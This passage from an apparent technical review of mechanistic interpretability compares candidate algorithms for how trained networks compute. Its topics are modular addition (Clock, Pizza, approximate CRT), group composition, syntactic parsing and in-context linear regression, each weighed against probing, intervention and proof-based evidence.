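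This pattern suggested numerical integration, in which one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and with infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral with a known value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the Clock's score, which the network then scales by the Pizza's factor. In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%.

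But the Clock formula fit the network's complete logits better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86% for the Pizza. This is because most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. For numbers 29 apart, the Pizza's factor is 0.03 at frequency 1 but 0.999 at frequency 2. The second frequency therefore adds to the correct logit where the Pizza is weakest, which makes the total look much like a Clock.

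A good fit to the logits is thus weak evidence for either algorithm. The Clock formula would fit even a pure Pizza's logits at 81% (close to 8/π²), because the two formulas differ only by a factor that is often near 1. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues measured is higher than a pure Pizza would produce, but no higher than what Yip and colleagues found in networks they had strong reason to call Pizzas.

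### Narrowing down the answer with remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for a single description of all these networks and took one from number theory. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, one can recover a number from its remainders. Suppose n = 91, which is 7 × 13, and the answer is 3 mod 7 and 10 mod 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

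The theorem doesn't apply directly to most of these networks, because 59 and 113 are prime and can't be split into factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced *approximate cosets*. With n = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so a neuron that follows it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form an exact coset. With n = 67, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron's value drifts a little from 0 to 6 to 12. The numbers close to a peak of the wave, where the value is still high, form the approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and only the correct answer is in all of them.

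This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, the correct logit leads every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead of 0.1 per frequency when n = 59, and twelve are enough when n = 1,000,000. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of n and found that the number grows roughly with the logarithm of n, whether n is prime or composite.

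Their algorithm, which they call the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*, leaves open how the network combines a and b. They compare it to a textbook search procedure that a programmer can implement with different data structures, and treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations. It is therefore compatible with almost everything earlier researchers observed, but also less informative. Pîslar and colleagues' candidate that specified only the total of three numbers scored perfectly for much the same reason. The prediction about the number of frequencies is more valuable, because a network could have violated it.

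### One shape for both networks

Several of the same researchers then argued that the Clock and the Pizza don't differ even as implementations. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (December 2025) grouped all the MLP neurons that share a frequency. They treated the group's values before the ReLU as one point for each pair (a, b) and examined the shape that these points form. If the attention layer had already added the angles, as Zhong and colleagues' version of the Clock requires, pairs with the same sum would land on the same spot and the shape would be a circle. If the layer had only averaged the points for a and b, the shape would be a filled disc, since the midpoint of two points on a circle can lie anywhere inside it.

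Both kinds of transformer, including the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, produced a disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved that only two shapes are possible if each neuron simply adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with some symmetry between the inputs. The shape is a disc if the two waves have the same offset in each neuron and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the offsets are independent, so a circle can't occur. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

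To check this on a larger scale, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs activate each neuron most strongly. On a measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 from a third design, which has no attention, receives the embeddings of a and b side by side, and formed a torus.

The appendices make the case look less complete. On gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of transformer are still far apart as groups (0.77 on a distance measure of the same type), though some individual networks overlap. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also respond directly to a + b, so their attention does multiply a little. The disc describes the ReLU's input, whereas Nanda and colleagues found their waves in a + b in its output and credited attention and the MLP layer jointly with producing them. The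 new result therefore counts mainly against the idea that attention adds the angles by itself.

Research in 2026 has added detail without settling on one name for the algorithm. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks that add the embeddings directly, with n = 23. They describe the neurons as noisy voters whose errors cancel out when their offsets are evenly spread. The cancellation is imperfect in the simplified version they use for proofs, which squares its activations. For 3 + 5, the algebra gives a peak at the correct answer, 8, and two false peaks half as high at 6 and 10, which are double the inputs. It also gives each frequency's logits the Pizza's form, except that the factor is cos² instead of |cos|.

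Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, seem to report the opposite, but the two findings probably don't conflict. They trained networks with n = 31 using many different learning rules, and every network that grokked passed their tests for the Clock's Fourier computation but not those for the Pizza. The number of neurons involved ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256 in their main comparison. These networks receive a and b side by side and have no attention, much like the design that formed a torus, where the neurons' overall activity hardly depends on a − b. One would expect Clock-like logits from such a design.

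In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that networks arrange numbers in circles because of weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Keeping 97 possible answers as far apart as possible would take 96 dimensions. A circle takes only two, and although it separates the answers a little less well, it incurs a much smaller penalty. However, their analysis starts from output weights that already lie in a plane, so it explains a single circle better than the five in Nanda and colleagues' network.

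### From clocks to shuffled cards

Adding angles amounts to doing one rotation after another. The rotations of a clock hand form a *group*, a collection of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, called S5. A network can learn to combine two shuffles the same way it learns to add, from symbols and correct answers. Unlike in addition, swapping the order of two shuffles usually changes the result.

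Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock to all finite groups with the help of representation theory, which studies how matrices can stand in for the members of a group. A *representation* ρ gives each member a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. Their candidate, *group composition via representations*, works as follows:

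1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and take the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The trace is largest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score. In a network trained on S5, Chughtai and colleagues found two representations. One records only whether a shuffle consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, the *standard* representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together, their traces explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and using only this part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. Other networks used the same method but often with different representations, so Chughtai and colleagues accepted only a weak form of universality.

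In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They plotted the values of single neurons before the ReLU and noticed that each input contributed only a few distinct values. The shuffles that share a value form a coset, such as all those that move the card in place 5 to place 2.

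One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. This happens if the first shuffle moves the card to some place and the second moves it on from there to place 1. The neuron adds one value for each shuffle:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
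| Value if the second shuffle moves the card from this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in place 5 to place 1, the sum is −6. A sum of zero always means the card ends up in place 1. The ReLU outputs zero for both sums, so the network needs another neuron with the opposite signs to tell the two cases apart. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place together identify the whole shuffle.

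Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the cosets that fit each neuron best. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit any cosets left accuracy unchanged. They also changed the networks to test their account's predictions. Reversing the signs of both inputs' values should do no harm, because zero stays zero, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one input's signs reduced accuracy to 0%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which should make each neuron a better detector of zero, reduced the loss even though the networks had never trained with it.

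They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the even-or-odd representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also offered an explanation for why the logits fit the traces. The trace in the standard representation is the number of cards that a shuffle leaves in place, minus one. When the shuffle is ab followed by the reverse of c, the cards left in place are those that ab and c move to the same position. A network that adds up the results of many coset checks would produce much the same count, so both accounts predict this fit.

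### Explanations that yield a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had described the neurons correctly but incompletely. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the ReLU could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues hadn't explained why a neuron has its particular values, since many other values would also add up to zero in the right cases.

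The new account combines the two. Shuffling three cards corresponds to rotating or flipping an equilateral triangle, which rearranges its three corners. Similarly, the standard representation of S5 rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions as the shuffle rearranges the five cards. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues call such a collection of vectors a *ρ-set*. After the shuffles have moved the vectors, each neuron compares the positions of two of them along a fixed line. The five values in the table above can be read as the five vectors' positions on that line. The researchers proved that a neuron's response to one input fits this description if and only if it fits both earlier ones.

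The ρ-sets also explain a result that had been a puzzle in the earlier work: networks learn the standard representation much more often than a close relative with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation but 10 for its relative. Since the network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, the standard representation takes 25 neurons and its relative takes 100.

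To test their explanation, they used *compact proofs*, a method from earlier work by Gross and colleagues that turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. One can always measure a network's accuracy by running it on all inputs, which for S5 means 14,400 pairs. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work. The method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
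2. Calculate by how much the correct answer leads in the idealised network. If the ρ-set explanation holds, this lead is the same for all pairs, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones for each pair.
4. Count the pairs where the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

Suppose the lead is 5, and the limit is 3 for 70% of the pairs and 8 for the rest. The guaranteed accuracy is then 70%, even if the real network never makes a mistake. A wrong explanation produces an idealised network that is too different from the real one, which shrinks the guaranteed accuracy towards zero but can't make the guarantee false.

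Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Using their explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. For about half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Many of these deviated from the explanation, for example because the line wasn't the same for all neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. A guarantee based on cosets alone was 0% for every network, and the team couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

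These zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because translating an informal explanation into a proof requires judgement. The team acknowledged that some worst-case assumptions in its coset proof may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is more informative than a zero. It may also be more informative than a successful intervention, because when the team repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't have been using the coset method, the effects were in the same direction as before.

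Yip and colleagues wanted the same kind of guarantee for their account of the MLP layer. Without trying every input, they showed that the integral formula was off by at most 48% to 70%. The true error was 3% to 5%, so much of the approximation's accuracy is still unexplained.

### Different algorithms or different descriptions

As formulas, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, because they compute different intermediate quantities and predict different logits for numbers that lie opposite each other. But trained transformers seem to differ in degree. Those with fixed attention average the two points and then compensate for the Pizza's weak spots, while ordinary ones mostly average but also multiply a little. Whether their methods count as one algorithm or two depends on how much variation a single description may cover. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is compatible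 with both the Clock and the Pizza, because it describes what the frequencies do together and doesn't specify how each one combines the inputs.

The dispute about shuffles was partly of the same kind, since matrices and cosets each gave an incomplete description of the same neurons. But the teams also had a real disagreement about the mechanism. Neither later team found the separate matrix multiplication step in the form that Chughtai and colleagues had proposed. In the ρ-set account, the network reaches the same final scores by comparing positions along a line.

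An apparent difference between algorithms can also come entirely from the researcher's choice of mathematics. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this to the order in which they had listed the numbers. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if one replaces each number with its *discrete logarithm*, the power of a fixed base that equals that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3²⁺⁴, or 3⁶, which is 1. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by their logarithms, the difference disappeared, and the multiplication networks turned out to use the Clock algorithm too.

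All these candidates came from the mathematics of the task, which was fully known in advance. It is unclear how far that helps with a network that has learned many tasks at once. For example, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B reuses its ordinary base-10 addition for months and weekdays rather than using a separate circle.

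## Candidates from linguistics and parsing

Linguists have long described which intermediate structures a sentence processor needs, although nobody can write down a formula for English as one can for modular addition. To understand "The baker who sells old chairs sleeps", a person or a program has to work out that "old chairs" is a unit, that it is the object of "sells", and that the baker is the one who sleeps. Each of these facts can become a variable in a causal model. Computer scientists have also written many *parsers*, programs that recover the structure of a sentence, and each parser is a candidate algorithm. Different parsers can build the same structure in different ways, so the structure alone doesn't determine the algorithm.

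### Two ways to work through brackets

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used arithmetic as a stand-in for language, because brackets nest as phrases do and every expression has a definite meaning. They trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to calculate sums and differences with nested brackets.

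They wrote down two strategies that a network could follow. The *recursive* strategy finishes each bracket separately. It sets the result so far aside, starts again from zero inside the bracket, and combines the two when the bracket closes. The *cumulative* strategy keeps one running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. Here are both for 5 − (2 − 7):

| Symbol read | 5 | − | ( | 2 | − | 7 | ) |
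|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative: running total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Recursive: current bracket | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −5 | 10 |
| Recursive: set aside | | | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |

Both strategies end at 10, but after reading the 2, the cumulative strategy holds 3 and the recursive one holds 2. The cumulative strategy then adds the 7 because the two minus signs cancel.

To find out which values the network held, Hupkes and colleagues trained *diagnostic classifiers*, probes that use the network's memory after each symbol to predict the value a strategy's variable should have at that moment. The probes were linear so that they could read out a value but do little computing. In the best network, whose memory held only 15 numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative totals and 0.52 with the recursive values on expressions containing nine numbers.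 Another probe could tell whether the network was in adding or subtracting mode with 93% accuracy on these expressions and at least 98% on those with up to five numbers.

The probes did badly on expressions like 5 − (2 − (7 − 1)), in which all the brackets close at the end, and so did the network itself. These expressions should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because no number follows a closing bracket and the strategy never has to return to an earlier mode. The values that the probes read out also drifted gradually from symbol to symbol, whereas the strategy's total stays constant and then jumps. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy, and that a version that takes in information more gradually would fit better. They had good evidence that the cumulative strategy describes the network better than the recursive one does, but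 they didn't write down or test the gradual version.

### Looking for a parser's table

Parsers for natural language usually have to deal with ambiguity, since a group of words may look like a phrase and turn out not to be one. *Chart parsing* handles this with a table that has an entry for every *span*, or stretch of consecutive words. The best-known version is the *CKY algorithm*, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. It needs a grammar, a list of rules such as "a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase makes a sentence", and fills the table from short spans to long ones. For "cats chase dogs":

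1. It labels the single words. "Cats" and "dogs" are noun phrases, and "chase" is a verb.
2. It tries the spans of two words. "Chase dogs" is a verb phrase, because a verb followed by a noun phrase makes one. No rule fits "cats chase", so that entry stays empty.
3. It tries the whole sentence with every possible split. "Cats" plus "chase dogs" makes a sentence, and "cats chase" plus "dogs" doesn't.

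Each step reuses the entries from earlier steps, so the parser never analyses the same span twice. Programmers call this *dynamic programming*. If the rules have probabilities, the table can also record the most likely analysis of each span.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for such a table in transformers the size of GPT-2 small. They considered English grammars too easy, because a network with about 100,000 weights could learn one, so they invented harder ones. These generate strings of a few hundred symbols, mostly with an alphabet of three, and are so ambiguous that a person who knew the rules might need half an hour and scratch paper to check a single string. Trained only on these strings, the transformers with a suitable position encoding learned to continue them almost perfectly.

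Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes to predict from the last layer which types of phrase each symbol belonged to, from the smallest phrases up to the largest. On the hardest grammar, the probes were right 86% to 100% of the time in the standard transformer, depending on the size of the phrase, compared with 45% to 71% in a network with random weights. The information about a phrase was available at its last symbol or right beside it. To merge two neighbouring phrases into a larger one, a network that stores information this way has to attend from the end of the second phrase to the end of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the attention typical of each distance and found that the remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring phrases.

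They took this as strong evidence that the transformers largely mimic dynamic programming, but accepted that they couldn't tell which of the exponentially many possible versions a transformer uses. There are two reasons for more caution. First, the probes looked only for phrases in the correct structure, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the "backbone" of the table. Any successful parser would have to find those, while a chart parser also fills in entries for phrases that fit the rules locally but don't belong to the final structure. Second, they trained a variant whose attention always averages over fixed stretches of the preceding symbols, so it can't single out the ends of phrases. This variant still did better than the standard GPT-2 design, and probes read phrase types from it with 93% to 100% accuracy on the hardest grammar. A network can therefore hold this information without the attention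 pattern.

### A reason for a network to parse

A parser is a more plausible candidate if running it would help the network with its training task. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, showed this for models like BERT, a 2018 Google transformer that learned by filling in hidden words. Their candidate was the *inside-outside algorithm*, a relative of CKY that adds up the probabilities of all possible analyses. The inside probability I_A(i, j) is the probability that a phrase of type A produces exactly the words from i to j:

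$$I_A(i,j)=\sum_{k}\;\sum_{A\to B\,C} P(A\to B\,C)\cdot I_B(i,k)\cdot I_C(k+1,j)$$

The sum runs over every rule that splits A into two parts, B and C, and over every point k where the split could fall. A second pass, from long spans to short ones, computes the outside probability, which is the probability of all the other words given a gap of type A between i and j. To fill in a hidden word, a model can take the outside probability of each word class at the gap, multiply it by the probability that the class produces a given word, and add up the results. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method achieves a lower loss on text generated from a grammar of this kind.

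They also worked out the weights of a transformer that runs the algorithm, and the exact version was enormous:

| For sentences of 25 words | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | about 50 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Approximate algorithm | 51 | 15 | about 1,300 |
| BERT | 12 | 12 | 768 |

The approximate version ignores rare types of phrase and compresses the rest, which lowers the parsing F1 score from 79 to 71 out of 100. F1 combines the share of true phrases found with the share of proposed phrases that are right. The approximate version is still about four times as deep as BERT, because each layer handles only one span length.

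Zhao and colleagues trained BERT-style models on text generated from an English grammar. The text was grammatical but meaningless, so a probe couldn't use word meanings to guess the structure. A small non-linear probe on a 12-layer model could estimate the probability that a span of words is a phrase. Its estimates had a correlation with the algorithm's values of 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans.

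However, a model with only three layers reached 0.91 and 0.75. If each layer handled one span length, three layers would be too few to reach spans of ten words, so the small model must have estimated these probabilities some other way. The larger model might have done the same.

Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023), in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, looked at the outputs instead. They trained transformers to predict the analysis that CKY would give. On standard English text, their parser scored 95.6, compared with 95.5 for a similar parser that ran a form of CKY on top of a transformer, and it was about twice as fast. CKY always finds the best analysis, but on randomly generated grammars the transformer's score fell from 98 with 100 rules to 88 with 400 and 75 with 800, as the sentences became more ambiguous. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop, because they had added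 training sentences until more no longer helped. They concluded that these transformers don't run anything like CKY. The lowest score rose to 82 when they made the network more similar to CKY by reusing the same weights in every layer and changing how it produced its answer.

### Readable but unused

The probing results also share the general weakness of probes, because a network can contain the information a parser would need without running the parser's steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives an extreme example, a network that adds a, b and c with three neurons. The first neuron computes a + b, the second computes a + b + c, and the third copies c. The output is the value of the second neuron, so a probe can read a + b perfectly from the first neuron even though the output doesn't depend on that neuron.

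The same paper contains an early attempt to test a linguistic candidate by interchange interventions. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The candidate came from *natural logic*, a theory of how people and programs can draw such conclusions directly from the words, without translating the sentences into formulas. It compares matching words, then the phrases that contain them, and finally the whole sentences. Suppose the two sentences are:

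- "Every baker eats some bread."
- "Every baker eats some fresh bread."

"Bread" is more general than "fresh bread", so the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. In the pair "Some professor sells some old chair" and "Some professor sells some chair", the second sentence does follow, because "old chair" is more specific than "chair". The relation between the objects is a variable in the causal model. If a network also computes this variable, copying the activations that hold it from the chair pair into the bread pair should change the network's answer for the bread pair to "follows".

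Geiger and colleagues ran such swaps in a version of BERT that they had trained on half a million pairs of sentences. It was right on 88.5% of new pairs. For each of the model's variables, they tried many places in the network, with up to a million ordered pairs of examples for each. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between two members worked in both directions. BERT had a sizeable group for nearly all the variables. An older type of network, which was right only 46% of the time, had much smaller groups.

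Probes could read the relation between the two objects at nearly every place the researchers examined, whereas swaps worked at only a few. Swaps worked best in the fourth layer, at the position of the object's adjective in the first sentence. The probes also passed a common check, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy. This check can detect a probe that is powerful enough to learn anything, but it can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

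The result is less surprising because Geiger and colleagues had also given BERT the correct relations for the smaller phrases during training. Without these extra examples, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. BERT had therefore been taught the candidate's intermediate steps directly, though nothing forced it to use them when judging whole sentences. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a BERT model trained with additional examples had excellent accuracy on this task but a very low IIA for the variable tested. When the researchers trained the network on the swaps themselves, accuracy and IIA were both nearly perfect, as long as the variable was placed in the sixth layer or later. Evidently, a network can do this task well whether or not it has the linguists' variable at the chosen location.

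### Learning the roles

In natural logic and chart parsing, the researcher decides in advance which structure to look for. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, let a second network find the structure. They started from a proposal by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky about how a vector could represent a sentence. Simply adding up a vector for each word won't do, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. In a *tensor product representation*, each word, or *filler*, is paired with a *role*, such as subject or object:

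$$e = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here f is the vector for a filler, r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b convert the sum into the network's format.

Soulos and colleagues studied a recurrent network that translates commands into actions, for example "jump twice" into two jumps. It was right on 98.5% of new commands. They replaced the network's entire memory of a command with the vector from the equation and checked whether it still produced the right actions. They did this for several *role schemes*, sets of rules that assign a role to each word:

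| Role scheme | Commands still correct |
|---|---|
| Position counted from the left | 6.7% |
| Position counted from the right | 7.0% |
| Both positions | 10.7% |
| Place in a tree | 4.3% |
| Neighbouring words | 44.0% |
| The same role for every word | 4.5% |
| Learned by a second network | 94.8% |

Using places in a tree as roles did no better than ignoring word order, though it is perhaps the most natural choice for a linguist. If the researchers had tested only hand-designed schemes, they might have concluded that the network didn't represent commands as fillers and roles at all.

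The learned roles had no names, so a person still had to interpret them. One role occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after". Others mostly marked a word's position within its half of the command. The researchers wrote these patterns as rules, which predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of new commands. They could then edit individual words in the network's memory of a command. When they subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its role from the memory of "jump opposite left" and added the one for "around", the network switched to the actions for "jump around left". Making several such edits in a row usually worked too.

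This is good causal evidence that the network uses these fillers and roles. But the fillers and roles describe a data structure, and Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network's weights build it from the words. The method also found no convincing structure in four networks trained to represent ordinary English sentences. For three of them, giving every word the same role worked about as well as any other way of assigning roles.

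The evidence for large language models is more positive. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found that fillers and roles closely approximate the representations in seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Google's Gemma-3-27b. They studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b most closely, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. In the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could move "clever" from the role of subject's adjective to that of object's adjective, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

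The models seem to combine words and roles systematically rather than store a separate vector for every combination. McCoy and colleagues fitted their equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

### Syntax in current language models

Researchers have also examined whether the grammatical information that probes find in language models explains how well the models handle grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared the results of syntax probes with the models' performance on pairs of sentences that test a particular rule. The probe results didn't explain the performance, with mismatches in about 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Earlier researchers erased the information that a probe relies on, which sometimes changed a model's behaviour as expected, but according to *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*,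 the effects weren't consistent across models and probes.

More recent work intervenes on the models directly. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does this for three grammatical phenomena, after checking that the models can handle them. As a control, it trains interventions on random labels. Its main conclusion is that the mechanisms follow *typology*, the classification of languages by their structure.

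Attention heads that link verbs to their subjects are a particularly tempting candidate because they look like they perform a step of parsing, but *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) calls the evidence for their causal role "mixed to negative". The paper tested these heads by forcing them to attend to the wrong noun. In a sentence that begins "The baker near the oven", for example, the heads would attend to "oven" instead of "baker". If the model relies on the heads to find the subject, it should then prefer continuations that describe an oven. But the models' predictions still fitted the real subject better than the other noun, and interfering with these heads had a significantly larger effect than interfering with random ones on only one of two measures.

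This doesn't contradict the successful edits by McCoy and colleagues. They changed the role of a word in the model's representation of the sentence, whereas forcing a head to attend elsewhere changes only one route that information can take. The model may well use the subject's role and get it from other heads or earlier layers. In that case, the model would use the variable linguists proposed, but the researchers who matched it to these heads would be wrong about how the model computes it.

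## Candidates from classical computer science

Chart parsing belongs to both computer science and linguistics, and researchers have taken other candidate algorithms from computer science textbooks. These algorithms are useful candidates because computer scientists have already worked out how many steps each one needs and what it has computed after each step. If every layer of a network carries out one or more steps, a researcher can predict what the network should represent at each layer.

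### Learning a formula from examples

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input while their weights stay the same. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and often study it with *linear regression*. Each example pairs a list of numbers, x, with a weighted sum of those numbers, y. The coefficients, w, change from one input sequence to the next, so a transformer has to work them out from the examples to predict y for a new x.

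Three textbook methods are the main candidates. In the formulas, X contains the lists from all the examples, and S is short for XᵀX.

- *Gradient descent* starts with coefficients of zero, measures the errors on the examples, changes the coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, and repeats: w_new = w − η(Sw − Xᵀy), where η is the step size.
- *Ridge regression* uses a formula for the answer, w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where λ penalises large coefficients. With λ = 0, this is ordinary *least squares*. One can evaluate the formula by taking in one example at a time and correcting the inverse after each.
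- *Newton's method*, in its iterative form, starts with a rough guess M at the inverse of S and improves it with M_new = 2M − MSM. The coefficients are then MXᵀy.

With a single coefficient, it is easy to compare how fast the error shrinks. Suppose gradient descent and Newton's method both start at half the correct value, and each gradient step halves the error. Each Newton step squares it:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
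|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Error with Newton's method | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.0039 | 0.000015 |
| Gradient steps needed to match Newton's method | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

If a network runs Newton's method at a steady pace, the number of gradient steps needed to match it should grow exponentially from layer to layer. If the network instead runs ridge regression one example at a time, its error would fall because it has used more examples, and 40 examples would take 40 updates, each with its own group of layers.

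The best evidence for gradient descent comes from a very simple network. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed weights that make a single attention layer carry out exactly one gradient step. They simplified the layer by leaving out softmax, the operation that makes attention weights add up to one. When they trained such a layer on regression problems, its predictions matched those of one gradient step, even for inputs from a wider range than in training. After rescaling, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and the average of the two sets worked equally well.

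Networks with several layers did better than gradient descent with one step per layer. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant called GD++, which also transforms the lists of numbers at every step. For a five-layer network, they tuned two numbers per layer, and the fit became almost perfect. But averaging the trained and written weights now increased the loss, so the evidence for GD++ comes mainly from the network's predictions.

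*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary transformers of different depths with textbook methods. One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. When the researchers added noise to the target values, the ridge penalty λ that best fit a large transformer was the one statistical theory recommends for that amount of noise.

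However, different algorithms can produce the least-squares answer. Gradient descent and Newton's method both reach it if they run for long enough. Probes could read Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the coefficients from about layer 12, but the candidate methods all use Xᵀy to find the coefficients, so this order doesn't distinguish them.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied how the answer develops across the layers of a 12-layer transformer. They trained a separate output step for each layer so that every layer gave a prediction, then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent produced the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton steps. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single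 layers made as much progress as hundreds of these steps. On data that varied much more in some directions than in others, the transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 steps, while gradient descent needed 2,000.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these transformers, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. BFGS, a related method, showed the same steady pace, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer runs some *second-order* method, which uses information about how the slope of the error changes. They also proved that a transformer can run Newton's method at one step per layer, with eight extra layers for preparation and output. The trained network seems to make three steps per layer, so it can't be following that construction exactly.

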